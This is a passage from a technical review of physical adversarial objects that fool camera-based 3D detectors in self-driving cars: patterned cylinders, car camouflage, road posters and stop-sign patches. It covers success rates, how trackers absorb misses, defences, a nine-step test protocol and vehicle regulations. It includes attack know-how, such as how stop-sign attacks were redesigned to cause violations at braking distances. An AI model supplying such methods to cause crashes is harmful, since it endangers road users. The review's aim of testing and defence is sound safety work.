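| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The BEVDet results are the most informative because every detector in the simulated tests was a version of BEVFormer. They show that a pattern optimised on BEVFormer also hides a real car from a detector that builds its map differently.

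With 150 independent samples, each rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. BEVCA's lead over CNCA is too large to be chance on the first three detectors, but its 7-point lead on the last one could be. The real margins are probably wider, since photographs of one car are not independent. They are also hard to calculate, because at least some of the rates must be averages or include more than one prediction per sample. The unrounded CNCA rate for the last detector is 34.99 per cent, which no count out of 150 or fewer can produce.

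CNCA came closer to BEVCA on the real car than in simulation. In simulation, on BEVFormer-base without fine-tuning on simulator images, CNCA lowered average precision by 27 per cent and BEVCA by 74 per cent. On the real car, their success rates were 30 and 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it again suggests that any strange pattern may produce much of the effect.

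Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that lighting and distortion of the pattern on the bodywork affect the result, but leave measuring these effects to future work. BEVCA is also invasive, so its success rates are weak evidence about roadside objects.

### Posters that create false vehicles

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, tested a non-invasive object with the opposite goal, which is to make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. Their method, AdvRoad, uses a neural network to generate posters that resemble the road surface. A second network, trained on more than 2,000 aerial photographs of road surfaces, scores how realistic the posters look, and the optimisation combines this score with the detector's loss.

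In simulation, the posters measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres from the ego vehicle. An attack succeeded if the detector placed a box within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Attacks succeeded in 62.6 per cent of attempts against BEVDet and 44.5 per cent against BEVFormer, compared with 8.0 and 1.4 per cent for random posters.

A flat picture of a real vehicle also fooled BEVDet4D in 45.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 49.1 per cent for AdvRoad's optimised poster. For that detector, the poster's main advantage is that people are less likely to notice it.

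For the physical test, Jian Wang and colleagues used one forward-facing camera and trained a detector for it. They used LiDAR to help label the training data, but not for detection.

| Condition | False vehicles / attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit area | 170 / 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly hidden poster | 92 / 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 / 256 | 40.2% |
| Shaded area | 78 / 276 | 28.3% |
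| Indoors | 57 / 292 | 19.5% |

These are the most detailed physical results for a non-invasive object. Light appears to matter more than damage to the poster, though the scenes may differ in other ways. The table has no rate for a plain poster or an empty road, so it doesn't show how many of the false vehicles came from the pattern. The test also can't show whether the attack still works when a second camera sees the same stretch of road.

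### How much does the physical world take away?

The clearest comparison between a digital pattern and its physical version comes from a different kind of driving model, one that steers directly from camera images. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained such a model to steer a small remote-controlled car around an indoor track. They optimised a flat texture in a NeRF reconstruction of the room to push the car away from its intended path.

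Without an attack, the car's total deviation over the drive was 48. The average rose to 248 when the program inserted the texture into the car's live camera images. When a real monitor displayed the texture, the average was 76, with a standard deviation of 48 over five runs. The attack therefore added 28 to the deviation instead of 200, a drop of 86 per cent, although the car still occasionally left the track. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues suspect that the monitor altered the texture's appearance. The result may not carry over to BEV detectors, but it shows that an attack that works well when inserted into real camera images can lose most of its effect when the camera has to photograph the pattern.

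Cui and colleagues tested their traffic cone, AdvMTO, only by simulating it in recorded scenes, so their results don't show whether a real cone would work.

Still photographs also leave out motion. At 50 km/h, a car moves 14 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure. An object 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side smears across about 5 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,266 pixels, or 2 pixels in BEVDet's smaller input. At 40 metres, the smear is only a third of a pixel. Motion blur should therefore matter mostly for nearby objects and at night, when exposures are longer.

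A moving car also passes between sun and shade while its cameras adjust their exposure. Li and colleagues varied the rendered brightness for clear, rainy and night scenes when they optimised the printable texture, but a single brightness setting doesn't reproduce a shadow across half the cylinder, raindrops on the lens or reflections from a wet surface. The three physical detector tests have no separate results for rain or night.

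Results for detectors with a BEV memory, such as BEVFormer, can also depend on the earlier frames they receive. Lyu and colleagues tested BEVFormer but do not describe those frames. If the car and cameras stood still, the memory would hold nearly the same view repeatedly, which never happens when a car approaches at normal speed.

Cost partly explains such gaps. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard procedure for testing objects that fool LiDAR detectors. The formal procedure excludes physical trials because they are complex, expensive and lack common standards.

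### When does a missed detection matter?

A driving system usually has a tracker that links detections across frames and predicts where each object should be next. If the detector briefly misses a parked car, the tracker keeps the car's estimated position and the planner continues to avoid it.

Two settings determine how many detection errors the tracker can tolerate. It starts tracking an object after H successive detections and drops it after R successive misses. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) collected settings from two open driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, and from a research paper. The table converts R into time and distance at 20 camera frames per second. The last two columns give the chance that the detector misses R particular frames in a row, assuming misses are independent.

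| Tracker settings | H | R | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Chance at 45% misses | Chance at 90% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.25 s | 3.5 m | 1.8% | 59% |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 0.8% | 53% |
| Research paper | 4 | 40 | 2 s | 28 m | almost 0 | 1.5% |

If the detector missed an object in 45 per cent of frames at random, the tracker would therefore rarely lose an object it was already following. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because successive frames show nearly the same view.

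*SABER*'s success rate of 0.454 against BEVDet could mean very different outcomes on the road. A tracker could make up for most of the misses if the detector misses every vehicle in about half of the frames, but no tracker can help if the detector misses about half of the vehicles in every frame, because it never receives enough detections of those vehicles to start tracking them. Success rates from annotated nuScenes frames can't distinguish between the two cases, because a run of five or six misses can fit entirely between two of those frames.

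For a false vehicle, H matters more. A car at 50 km/h goes from 10 to 7 metres away from a poster in about 0.2 seconds, or four frames. With Apollo's settings, a poster that works only in this range would have to fool the detector in nearly every frame. At lower speeds, the car spends more frames in this range, so the poster has more chances to fool the detector.

A detection error may also have no effect on the planner. Missing a car in a parking bay doesn't matter if the planned path doesn't go near it, but a predicted box that is off by one metre can matter a great deal if the error places the car outside the ego vehicle's lane. Automatic emergency braking is a further safeguard if it has its own sensor, such as radar, but it will miss the same vehicle if it relies on the same camera detector.

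### Stop signs that vanish only at a distance

Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs for three of these attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four single-image detectors found the sign in each distance range. A driving simulator then dropped detections to match these rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a vehicle controller.

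The attacks hid the sign in 45 per cent of cases on average, and the best one in 71 per cent. None caused a violation in ten runs at each of 40, 48 and 56 km/h (25, 30 and 35 mph), counting only speeds at which the system stopped reliably for an ordinary sign. The attacks worked mainly at long range. By the time the car had to brake, the detector had usually detected the sign again and the tracker had started tracking it.

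Ningfei Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. They also corrected how often the optimiser sees each apparent size. For a sign of height L that appears s pixels tall, a focal length f, a constant speed v and a camera rate η, the number of frames per pixel of size is

η × f × L / (v × s²)

A car approaching an object at constant speed spends twice as long driving from 40 to 20 metres away as from 20 to 10, so the object appears small in the camera image much more often than large. Earlier attacks sampled all apparent sizes equally often.

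| Attack and detector | Design | Success, all distances | Success, critical distances | Violations at 40 / 48 / 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% / – / – |
| RP2, YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% / – / – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% / 0% / – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% / 100% / – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
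| FTE, YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

(The 10 per cent figure needed an additional smoothness penalty.)

An attack that succeeded 71 per cent of the time overall caused no violations, while one that succeeded 62 per cent of the time caused a violation in every run at 56 km/h. An attack's overall success rate against a detector is therefore a poor predictor of how the car will drive. The *SABER* cylinder has a similar weakness to the original stop-sign attacks, because it hides distant vehicles far more often than those within 20 metres.

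The harmless result also depends on hard braking. From 56 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s² and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². In a separate test of the original YOLOv5 attack at this speed, gentle braking led to violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's, while hard braking led to none. A system that prefers comfortable braking has to recognise objects from farther away, where these attacks work better.

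Some older attacks can also affect driving. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. The collision table has no results for ordinary clothing, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

The simulation may understate the danger because it dropped each detection independently within a distance range. If real misses come in long runs, they would make a tracker fail more often.

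### Attacks on complete driving systems

Later studies let the attacked model control a simulated car, so each mistake affects what the car sees next. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed optimised patches in the CARLA simulator and tested three public driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The programs use camera images to predict either a path or control commands.

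Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. For TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor an optimised patch that ignored differences in colour and lighting stopped the car, so a mismatch in colour can make an attack fail even in a simulator. Wong and colleagues switched off the lighting effects on the patches because daylight bleached the patches' colours, which made the successful attacks easier than they would be outdoors.

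Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT off course changed the predicted path but not the car's steering. If the predicted path deviates too far, TCP follows its GPS route instead, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers disabled this rule. NEAT stayed in its lane even with its rules disabled, probably because of its steering controller. The rest of the software can therefore block one kind of attack completely while letting another through. Stopping for a false obstacle is especially hard to overrule because it looks like normal cautious driving.

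Errors in an object's detected position can also affect braking. *SABER* shifts many boxes without removing them, and *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests the effects of such shifts in CARLA. The attacker sends false data to a car that shares LiDAR information with other vehicles, so the attack needs no physical object. In one scenario, the attack made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in four of ten cases, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, about 60 centimetres from impact. Attacks with the opposite aim caused needless braking on nine of twelve roads.

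*Off the Rails* (2026) uses recorded drives to test attacks on planning models. On one drive, a universal patch raised the collision rate of the DiffusionDrive planner from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, while a random patch left it unchanged. The collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may be based on only a dozen cases. Across all the drives, the share of DiffusionDrive's plans with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent, which is stronger evidence.

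*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes CARLA-style tests of UniAD, a driving model built on BEV features, among vehicles that behave dangerously. In one example, UniAD began to plan an evasive path but still crashed. This evidence about adversarial objects is less direct because the attack came from the other vehicles' movements, not from patterns on their surfaces.

*AD²* (2026) uses CARLA's driving score to evaluate attacks on two driving models. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that finishes the route after one such crash therefore scores 60, while one that stops halfway for a false obstacle scores 50. A lower driving score doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous driving, so collisions need a separate count.

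None of these system-level studies both tested a non-invasive object against a BEV 3D detector and measured how the car then drove. They relied on simulators, recorded drives or a small remote-controlled car, so they don't show how a commercial vehicle, with its own tracker and other sensors, would respond.

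## What should testing before deployment include, and which defences hold up?

Researchers have tried to protect BEV detectors with retraining, image filters and a network that repairs the BEV map. Some of these defences work well against existing attacks, but none of the tests shows whether a defended detector would withstand a new 3D object optimised against it. A carmaker would need to know this before deployment.

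### Retraining on pixel noise

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to a detector's training data so that it learns to give the right answer despite the attack. Li and colleagues tried a low-compute version on BEVDet. They replaced 10 per cent of the training data with images carrying PGD noise, which changed each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained the existing detector on this mixture for two epochs, or passes through the data, then tested it with the *SABER* cylinder optimised on the standard BEVDet. The results include occlusion handling.

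| | Standard BEVDet | Retrained BEVDet |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, unmodified scenes | 0.3086 | 0.2835 |
| mAP, plain cylinders | 0.2754 | 0.2514 |
| mAP, patterned cylinders | 0.1597 | 0.1764 |
| ASR at an IoU limit of 0.3 | 0.454 | 0.346 |
| ASR at an IoU limit of 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.380 |

The attack's success rate falls by about a quarter, so training on noise seems to give some protection against a solid object. The gain in accuracy is much smaller. Retraining raises mAP by 0.017 on scenes with patterned cylinders but lowers it by 0.025 on unmodified scenes, so it would raise average mAP only if the cylinders stood in more than about 60 per cent of scenes.

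Li and colleagues conclude that the cylinder can bypass simple defences. This conclusion is fair, and their test probably understates the problem because they didn't optimise a new cylinder for the retrained detector. It is also unclear how much the noise itself helped, since any further training changes the detector's weights and could weaken a pattern tuned to the old ones. Training for two extra epochs on ordinary images would have been a useful control.

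### Retraining on the object itself

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on 500 new simulator samples of the Audi covered in BEVCA, the camouflage that hides the car it covers. The samples used different camera settings from the test set. The scores are average precision for the detectors and IoU for the three segmentation models.

| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Share of loss recovered |
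|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |
| Lift, Splat, Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 93% |

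BEVFormer-base recovers almost completely, but BEVFormer-small regains less than half of what it lost. Lyu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

After retraining, Lift, Splat, Shoot segments the camouflaged Audi better than it segmented the normally painted one before, so retraining must have done more than undo the attack. The extra simulator images may have improved the model in general, or the model may have learned to treat the camouflage as a sign of a vehicle. A bold pattern that always marks a vehicle is easy to recognise once a network has seen it 500 times. Scores for normal paint after retraining would help separate these explanations, but Lyu and colleagues give none. They also didn't test a second camouflage, so their claim to have improved the models' robustness holds only for this pattern.

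In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen pasted pre-rendered views of their adversarial car into 30 per cent of the training images, then tested the detector against that car and a second one optimised in the same way. The detector's mAP was 0.181 with the first car in the scene and 0.130 with the second, which is about the score they report for the first car with no defence (0.132). The protection apparently did not carry over to the second car.

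Retraining also raised the clean mAP slightly, from 0.248 to 0.255. The size of the gain against the familiar car is less certain, because the undefended score of 0.132 may come from a differently trained detector. That score is identical to BEVDet's in the paper's main test, where BEVDet's clean mAP was 0.307 rather than 0.248. The gap between the two cars isn't affected, because both scores come from the retrained detector.

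Li, Lian and Chen blame the failure on the fixed object. Full adversarial training would keep replacing it, by searching for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E over x of max over z of L(f_θ(I(x, z)))

Here x is a training scene, z is the object's colours, I(x, z) is the scene with the object in it, and L is the detector's error. The inner maximum is the largest error any object can cause with the detector's current weights, so the object has to be optimised again whenever the weights change. Li, Lian and Chen considered this too computationally demanding. For *SABER*, one optimisation against BEVDet takes about 14 hours on eight GPUs, so 20 rounds would take almost 12 days. A compromise that needs less computation would be to optimise a new object every few epochs, add it to a collection, and keep some objects out of training for the final test.

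### Blurring and compressing the images

Filters are attractive because they need no retraining. Lyu and colleagues tested three filters on BEVFormer-base without changing the camouflage. The setting σ is the width of the blur, and lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Filter | AP, normal paint | AP, camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| Blurred BEV features, σ = 2 | 0.482 | 0.121 |
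| Blurred camera images, σ = 1 | 0.614 | 0.165 |
| Blurred camera images, σ = 2 | 0.612 | 0.283 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.615 | 0.150 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.620 | 0.113 |

Only the strongest image blur helps, and it still leaves the camouflaged car's score 54 per cent below the normal car's. JPEG compression makes the attack stronger. Lyu and colleagues' figures show the opposite of two claims in their text, that severe compression slightly weakens the attack and that it harms detection of the normal car.

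Filters of this kind remove fine detail, but the camouflage contains little of it because it was optimised with a smoothness penalty. An attacker who expected the filter could also include it in the optimisation, since blurring is differentiable and gradients would pass through it to the paint.

### Repairing the BEV map

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, leave the images alone and repair the BEV features instead. Their method has three steps.

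1. A small transformer network predicts the current BEV map from the previous repaired map and the ego vehicle's motion.
2. An attention layer compares this prediction with the map computed from the current, possibly corrupted images, and picks out the information that fits.
3. The program adds this information to the prediction:

f_rec = f_pred + α × A(f_pred, f_cur)

Here f_pred is the predicted map, f_cur is the current map, A is the attention layer, and α is a learned weight between 0 and 1. A low α means the detector relies mainly on the prediction.

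Zhuo and colleagues trained the repair network on five kinds of corruption: fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two types of adversarial noise, FGSM and PGD. They tested it on these and five others, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a longer optimisation to find a small change to the image. The repair raised BEVFormer-base's NDS from 0.282 to 0.502 under PGD and from 0.228 to 0.499 under Carlini–Wagner, compared with 0.518 on clean images without the repair. It slowed the detector slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4 predictions per second.

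Testing on corruptions left out of training improves on the retraining studies. But Zhuo and colleagues don't state whether they computed the noise against the defended model or only against the original, and their results suggest they used only the original. With the repair network attached to a segmentation model called SimpleBEV, the IoU under PGD rose from 0.308 to 0.324 as the noise limit quadrupled. On Lift, Splat, Shoot, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although FGSM takes only one step. A higher noise limit and more steps should normally make an attack at least as damaging, so the noise was probably not tailored to the repaired model's weaknesses.

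The method also seems to rely heavily on earlier frames. With the repair network, BEVFormer's segmentation IoU was 0.398 when the researchers blacked out one of the six cameras and 0.396 when they blacked out four. A detector that has lost two-thirds of its images could hardly maintain its score without the previous map. In a separate test, the prediction alone achieved 91 per cent of the full method's score.

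This could be a serious weakness against a roadside object. The object appears in the earlier frames too, so the previous map may already contain its effect. That effect moves across the map as a real object would, so the attention layer has little basis for rejecting it. Zhuo and colleagues corrupted 50 consecutive frames, and the IoU of Lift, Splat, Shoot fell by at most about 2 per cent, but they didn't test one fixed object seen from a moving car. A much better test would place the *SABER* cylinder in every frame, first with its old pattern and then with one optimised through the repair network.

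### What an adaptive attack adds

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises a new object against the whole defended system, including any filter or repair network. An invented example shows why this can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works.

Suppose an attacker can cover an object with stripes, spots or a mix of the two. Stripes alone lower the detector's confidence in a nearby car by 0.40 and spots alone lower it by 0.10, so the attacker chooses stripes. The carmaker then retrains the detector on the striped object, after which stripes lower confidence by only 0.05 but spots lower it by 0.35. A test with the striped object would suggest that retraining had removed 88 per cent of the damage, even though an attacker who switched to spots would still achieve 88 per cent of the original effect.

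The *Adv3D* result looks similar, although a real detector has far more than two weaknesses. A defence tested only on old objects may have replaced one weakness with another.

Adaptive attacks can also fail for technical reasons, which makes a defence look better than it is. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, which blocks the gradient, so the tester has to compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding. Two simple checks can help catch such failures. The attack should get stronger, or at least no weaker, with more optimisation steps and a larger permitted change. An object optimised on the defended detector should also work at least as well against it as one carried over from another detector. If either check fails, the tester should fix the attack before crediting the defence.

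### A test protocol

Most errors in the published results have a straightforward remedy. A test of a BEV detector against adversarial objects should include nine steps.

1. Compare the optimised object with a plain one and a randomly coloured one. Without the plain object, ordinary occlusion counts as a success for the pattern. Without the random one, the test can't separate optimisation from bright colours. Cui and colleagues made five random colourings of their traffic cone for each detector, matched them to the visible change in the optimised cone, and fixed them before running the detectors. The random cones scored 0.563 on DeepInteraction and 0.450 on BEVFusion, slightly more than the original cone. The optimised ones scored 0.028 and 0.368.

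2. Model occlusion in the images and in any LiDAR data. Otherwise, the pattern shows through vehicles that would hide it. In Li and colleagues' main tests, omitting this step made the cylinder's success rates at an IoU limit of 0.3 between 21 and 65 per cent higher.

3. Give the detector the earlier frames and LiDAR sweeps it would have on the road, with the object in all of them. A clean history can make the attack look weak, and a LiDAR history without the object distorts the baseline.

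4. Optimise on some streets and test on others. An object may otherwise exploit details of particular scenes. Cui and colleagues used 539 nuScenes scenes for optimisation, 161 for choosing between versions of the cone, and another 150 for the final test. They divided the first two groups by recording session, so that scenes from the same drive couldn't end up in both. They also screened the test positions and kept only 181 of 450, where all three detectors recognised the original cone. That makes the detectors easier to compare, but the results then describe only the 40 per cent of positions where the cone was easiest to find. A safety test should report the ordinary misses at the other positions as well.

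5. Test one object before testing many. The *SABER* cylinder's success rate against BEVDet was 0.175 with one randomly placed cylinder and 0.793 with ten, and a street is much more likely to contain one.

6. Report results by distance, with the number of vehicles in each range. An overall rate depends on where the test vehicles happen to be. The *SABER* cylinder's rates for its three distance ranges (0.366, 0.781 and 0.929) average 0.46 if 80 per cent of the vehicles are in the nearest range, 15 per cent in the middle and 5 per cent in the farthest. With a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the same cylinder would score 0.60.

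7. Calculate uncertainty over scenes instead of frames, and repeat the optimisation. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so treating them as independent makes a result look too precise.

8. Optimise a new object against every defended version of the detector. Old objects test only whether the defence stops old objects.

9. Follow up the worst failures in a simulator where the detector controls the car, and with a printed object in front of real cameras. A missed detection may have no effect on driving, and a rendered pattern may lose most of its effect in print.

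The seventh step makes a large difference. A common approximation for the effective number of independent samples is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per scene, and ρ the correlation between frames of the same scene. The *SABER* test has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 and one vehicle per frame, these frames provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. The margin of error for a 45 per cent success rate is then about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if every frame were independent.

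Cui and colleagues avoid having to guess the correlation by drawing whole scenes at random, with replacement, and recomputing the result 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the confidence interval. Lyu and colleagues state that their results are statistically significant because each test set has at least 150 samples, but sample size alone can't establish significance, especially when many of the samples show the same car.

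Confidence intervals computed over scenes do not capture random variation between optimisation runs. Five separate runs would give a rough estimate of that variation. Against BEVFormer, five *SABER* optimisations would take about 12 days on eight GPUs, which is a serious expense for a university but probably a small one for a carmaker. A smaller team could reduce this expense by running all five only on the versions it intends to release.

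The published evidence is not enough to set a pass mark, because nobody has measured how a roadside object's success rate against a BEV detector relates to collisions. For now, the protocol is better suited to comparing versions of a detector. For example, testers could require a new version to do no worse than the last one against objects optimised on each version.

### Why success rates can't be ranked

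Published success rates for these attacks are not directly comparable because they measure different effects. *SABER* reports 45 per cent for an object that hides the cars around it, BEVCA reports 50 per cent on a real car, and *AdvMTO* reports 86 per cent for a traffic cone that hides itself. Putting these rates in one list could mislead a buyer comparing detectors or a regulator comparing attacks, because it would make the cone look almost twice as dangerous as the object that hides other cars.

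| | *SABER* | BEVCA, real car | *AdvMTO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should disappear | Vehicles beside the object | The camouflaged car | The cone itself |
| Baseline | Plain grey cylinder | Normal paint | Original cone |
| Detection rule | IoU limit of 0.3 | IoU limit of 0.5 | Confidence of at least 0.3, within 1 m |
| Test set | 6,019 frames | 150 samples | 181 placements |
| Detector | BEVDet | BEVFormer-base | BEVFormer |
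| Success rate | 45.4% | 49.6% | 85.6% |

The rules for what counts as a detection can reverse a test result on their own. Suppose a detector correctly locates a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, with a confidence of 0.5, and an attack then changes its prediction in one of three ways.

| Change to the prediction | *SABER* rule | BEVCA rule | *AdvMTO* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moves 1.2 m forward (IoU 0.58) | Found | Found | Lost |
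| Box moves 0.8 m sideways (IoU 0.41) | Found | Lost | Found |
| Box stays, confidence falls to 0.25 | Found, unless the test discards weak boxes | Found, unless the test discards weak boxes | Lost |

An attack that mainly lowers confidence would do best under Cui and colleagues' rule, and one that moves boxes sideways under Lyu and colleagues'. The sideways error may be the worst of the three for driving.

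The studies also count successful attacks differently. Lyu and colleagues count the targets that the detector found with normal paint but missed with camouflage, whereas Li and colleagues compare the total numbers of detections. If a detector finds 100 vehicles with the plain cylinder, then misses 45 of them but finds 5 others with the patterned cylinder, the total falls to 60 and the *SABER* success rate is 40 per cent. Lyu and colleagues' method would give 45 per cent for the same predictions.

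Even within one study, the success rate depends on which cases are counted. In *AdvMTO*, the same recoloured cone has a success rate of 22.9 per cent against BEVFusion in one comparison and 21.1 per cent in another. This small difference comes entirely from the choice of positions. Each comparison kept only those where the detector also recognised a second reference object, which left 166 positions in the first and 142 in the second.

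A meaningful ranking of the objects would require testing them all on the same detector and scenes, with the same detection rule. Publishing the raw predictions would be even better, because anyone could then apply their own rule.

### What rules and standards ask for

None of the main rules and standards for road vehicles appears to require a test with an adversarial object, but they do call for evidence that such a test could help provide.

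ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Developers following it look for conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, including deliberate attacks, but includes an ordinary advertising column that happens to confuse the detector. A developer could therefore use adversarial objects to search for conditions that trigger failures, but the standard doesn't require it.

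ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of safety work to AI components in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. Its stated scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by AI components' errors and inadequate outputs, but doesn't single out adversarial inputs. The developer has to choose tests that support the safety argument.

UN Regulation 155 is binding where countries apply it, including in the European Union. It requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks and to test their security measures before a vehicle type gets approval. Its annex of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The annex doesn't list adversarial examples. It is open to interpretation whether a patterned post at the roadside counts as the same kind of threat, since nobody has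 touched the vehicle.

The early 2026 draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. It sets safety goals instead of a fixed list of test objects, so a manufacturer could choose to include results with adversarial objects in its safety case.

The EU AI Act addresses the problem most explicitly. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But the Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's separate approval legislation, so Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules under that legislation. Carmakers would have a specific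 duty to guard against adversarial examples only if the Commission included one in those rules.

### Are such attacks too rare to matter?

There is a good case for giving tests with adversarial objects a low priority. Someone who wants to cause a crash can drop a concrete block on the road, which requires no computing and works on every car. An optimised object usually requires access to the detector or a similar one, becomes less effective when printed, and may not change how the car drives. Drivers also meet fog and darkness every day. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, simulated darkness lowered the NDS of an undefended BEVFormer-base from 0.518 to 0.267, failed cameras lowered it to 0.298, and adversarial noise from PGD lowered it to 0.282. If ordinary conditions do as much damage as an attack, a limited test budget should go to them first.

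An optimised object is useful for testing even if no attacker ever builds one. An ordinary test set can only reveal failures that occur in it. If a detector passes 6,019 independent frames without a certain failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000. Consecutive frames from the same street are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence. Optimisation searches for the failure directly. For example, it showed that DeepInteraction can miss a cone because of the cone's colours alone, even with normal LiDAR points on it, which a high nuScenes score does not reveal.

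A failure that takes thousands of optimisation steps to find may never occur on a real street. A carmaker could check by collecting photographs of real roadside objects, such as painted bollards, advertising columns and wrapped bins, and rendering them beside vehicles as *SABER* does with its cylinder. If some of these objects also hide vehicles from the detector, the weakness is an everyday safety problem and deserves the same priority as fog. If none do, a modest routine test for each new version of the detector is probably enough.
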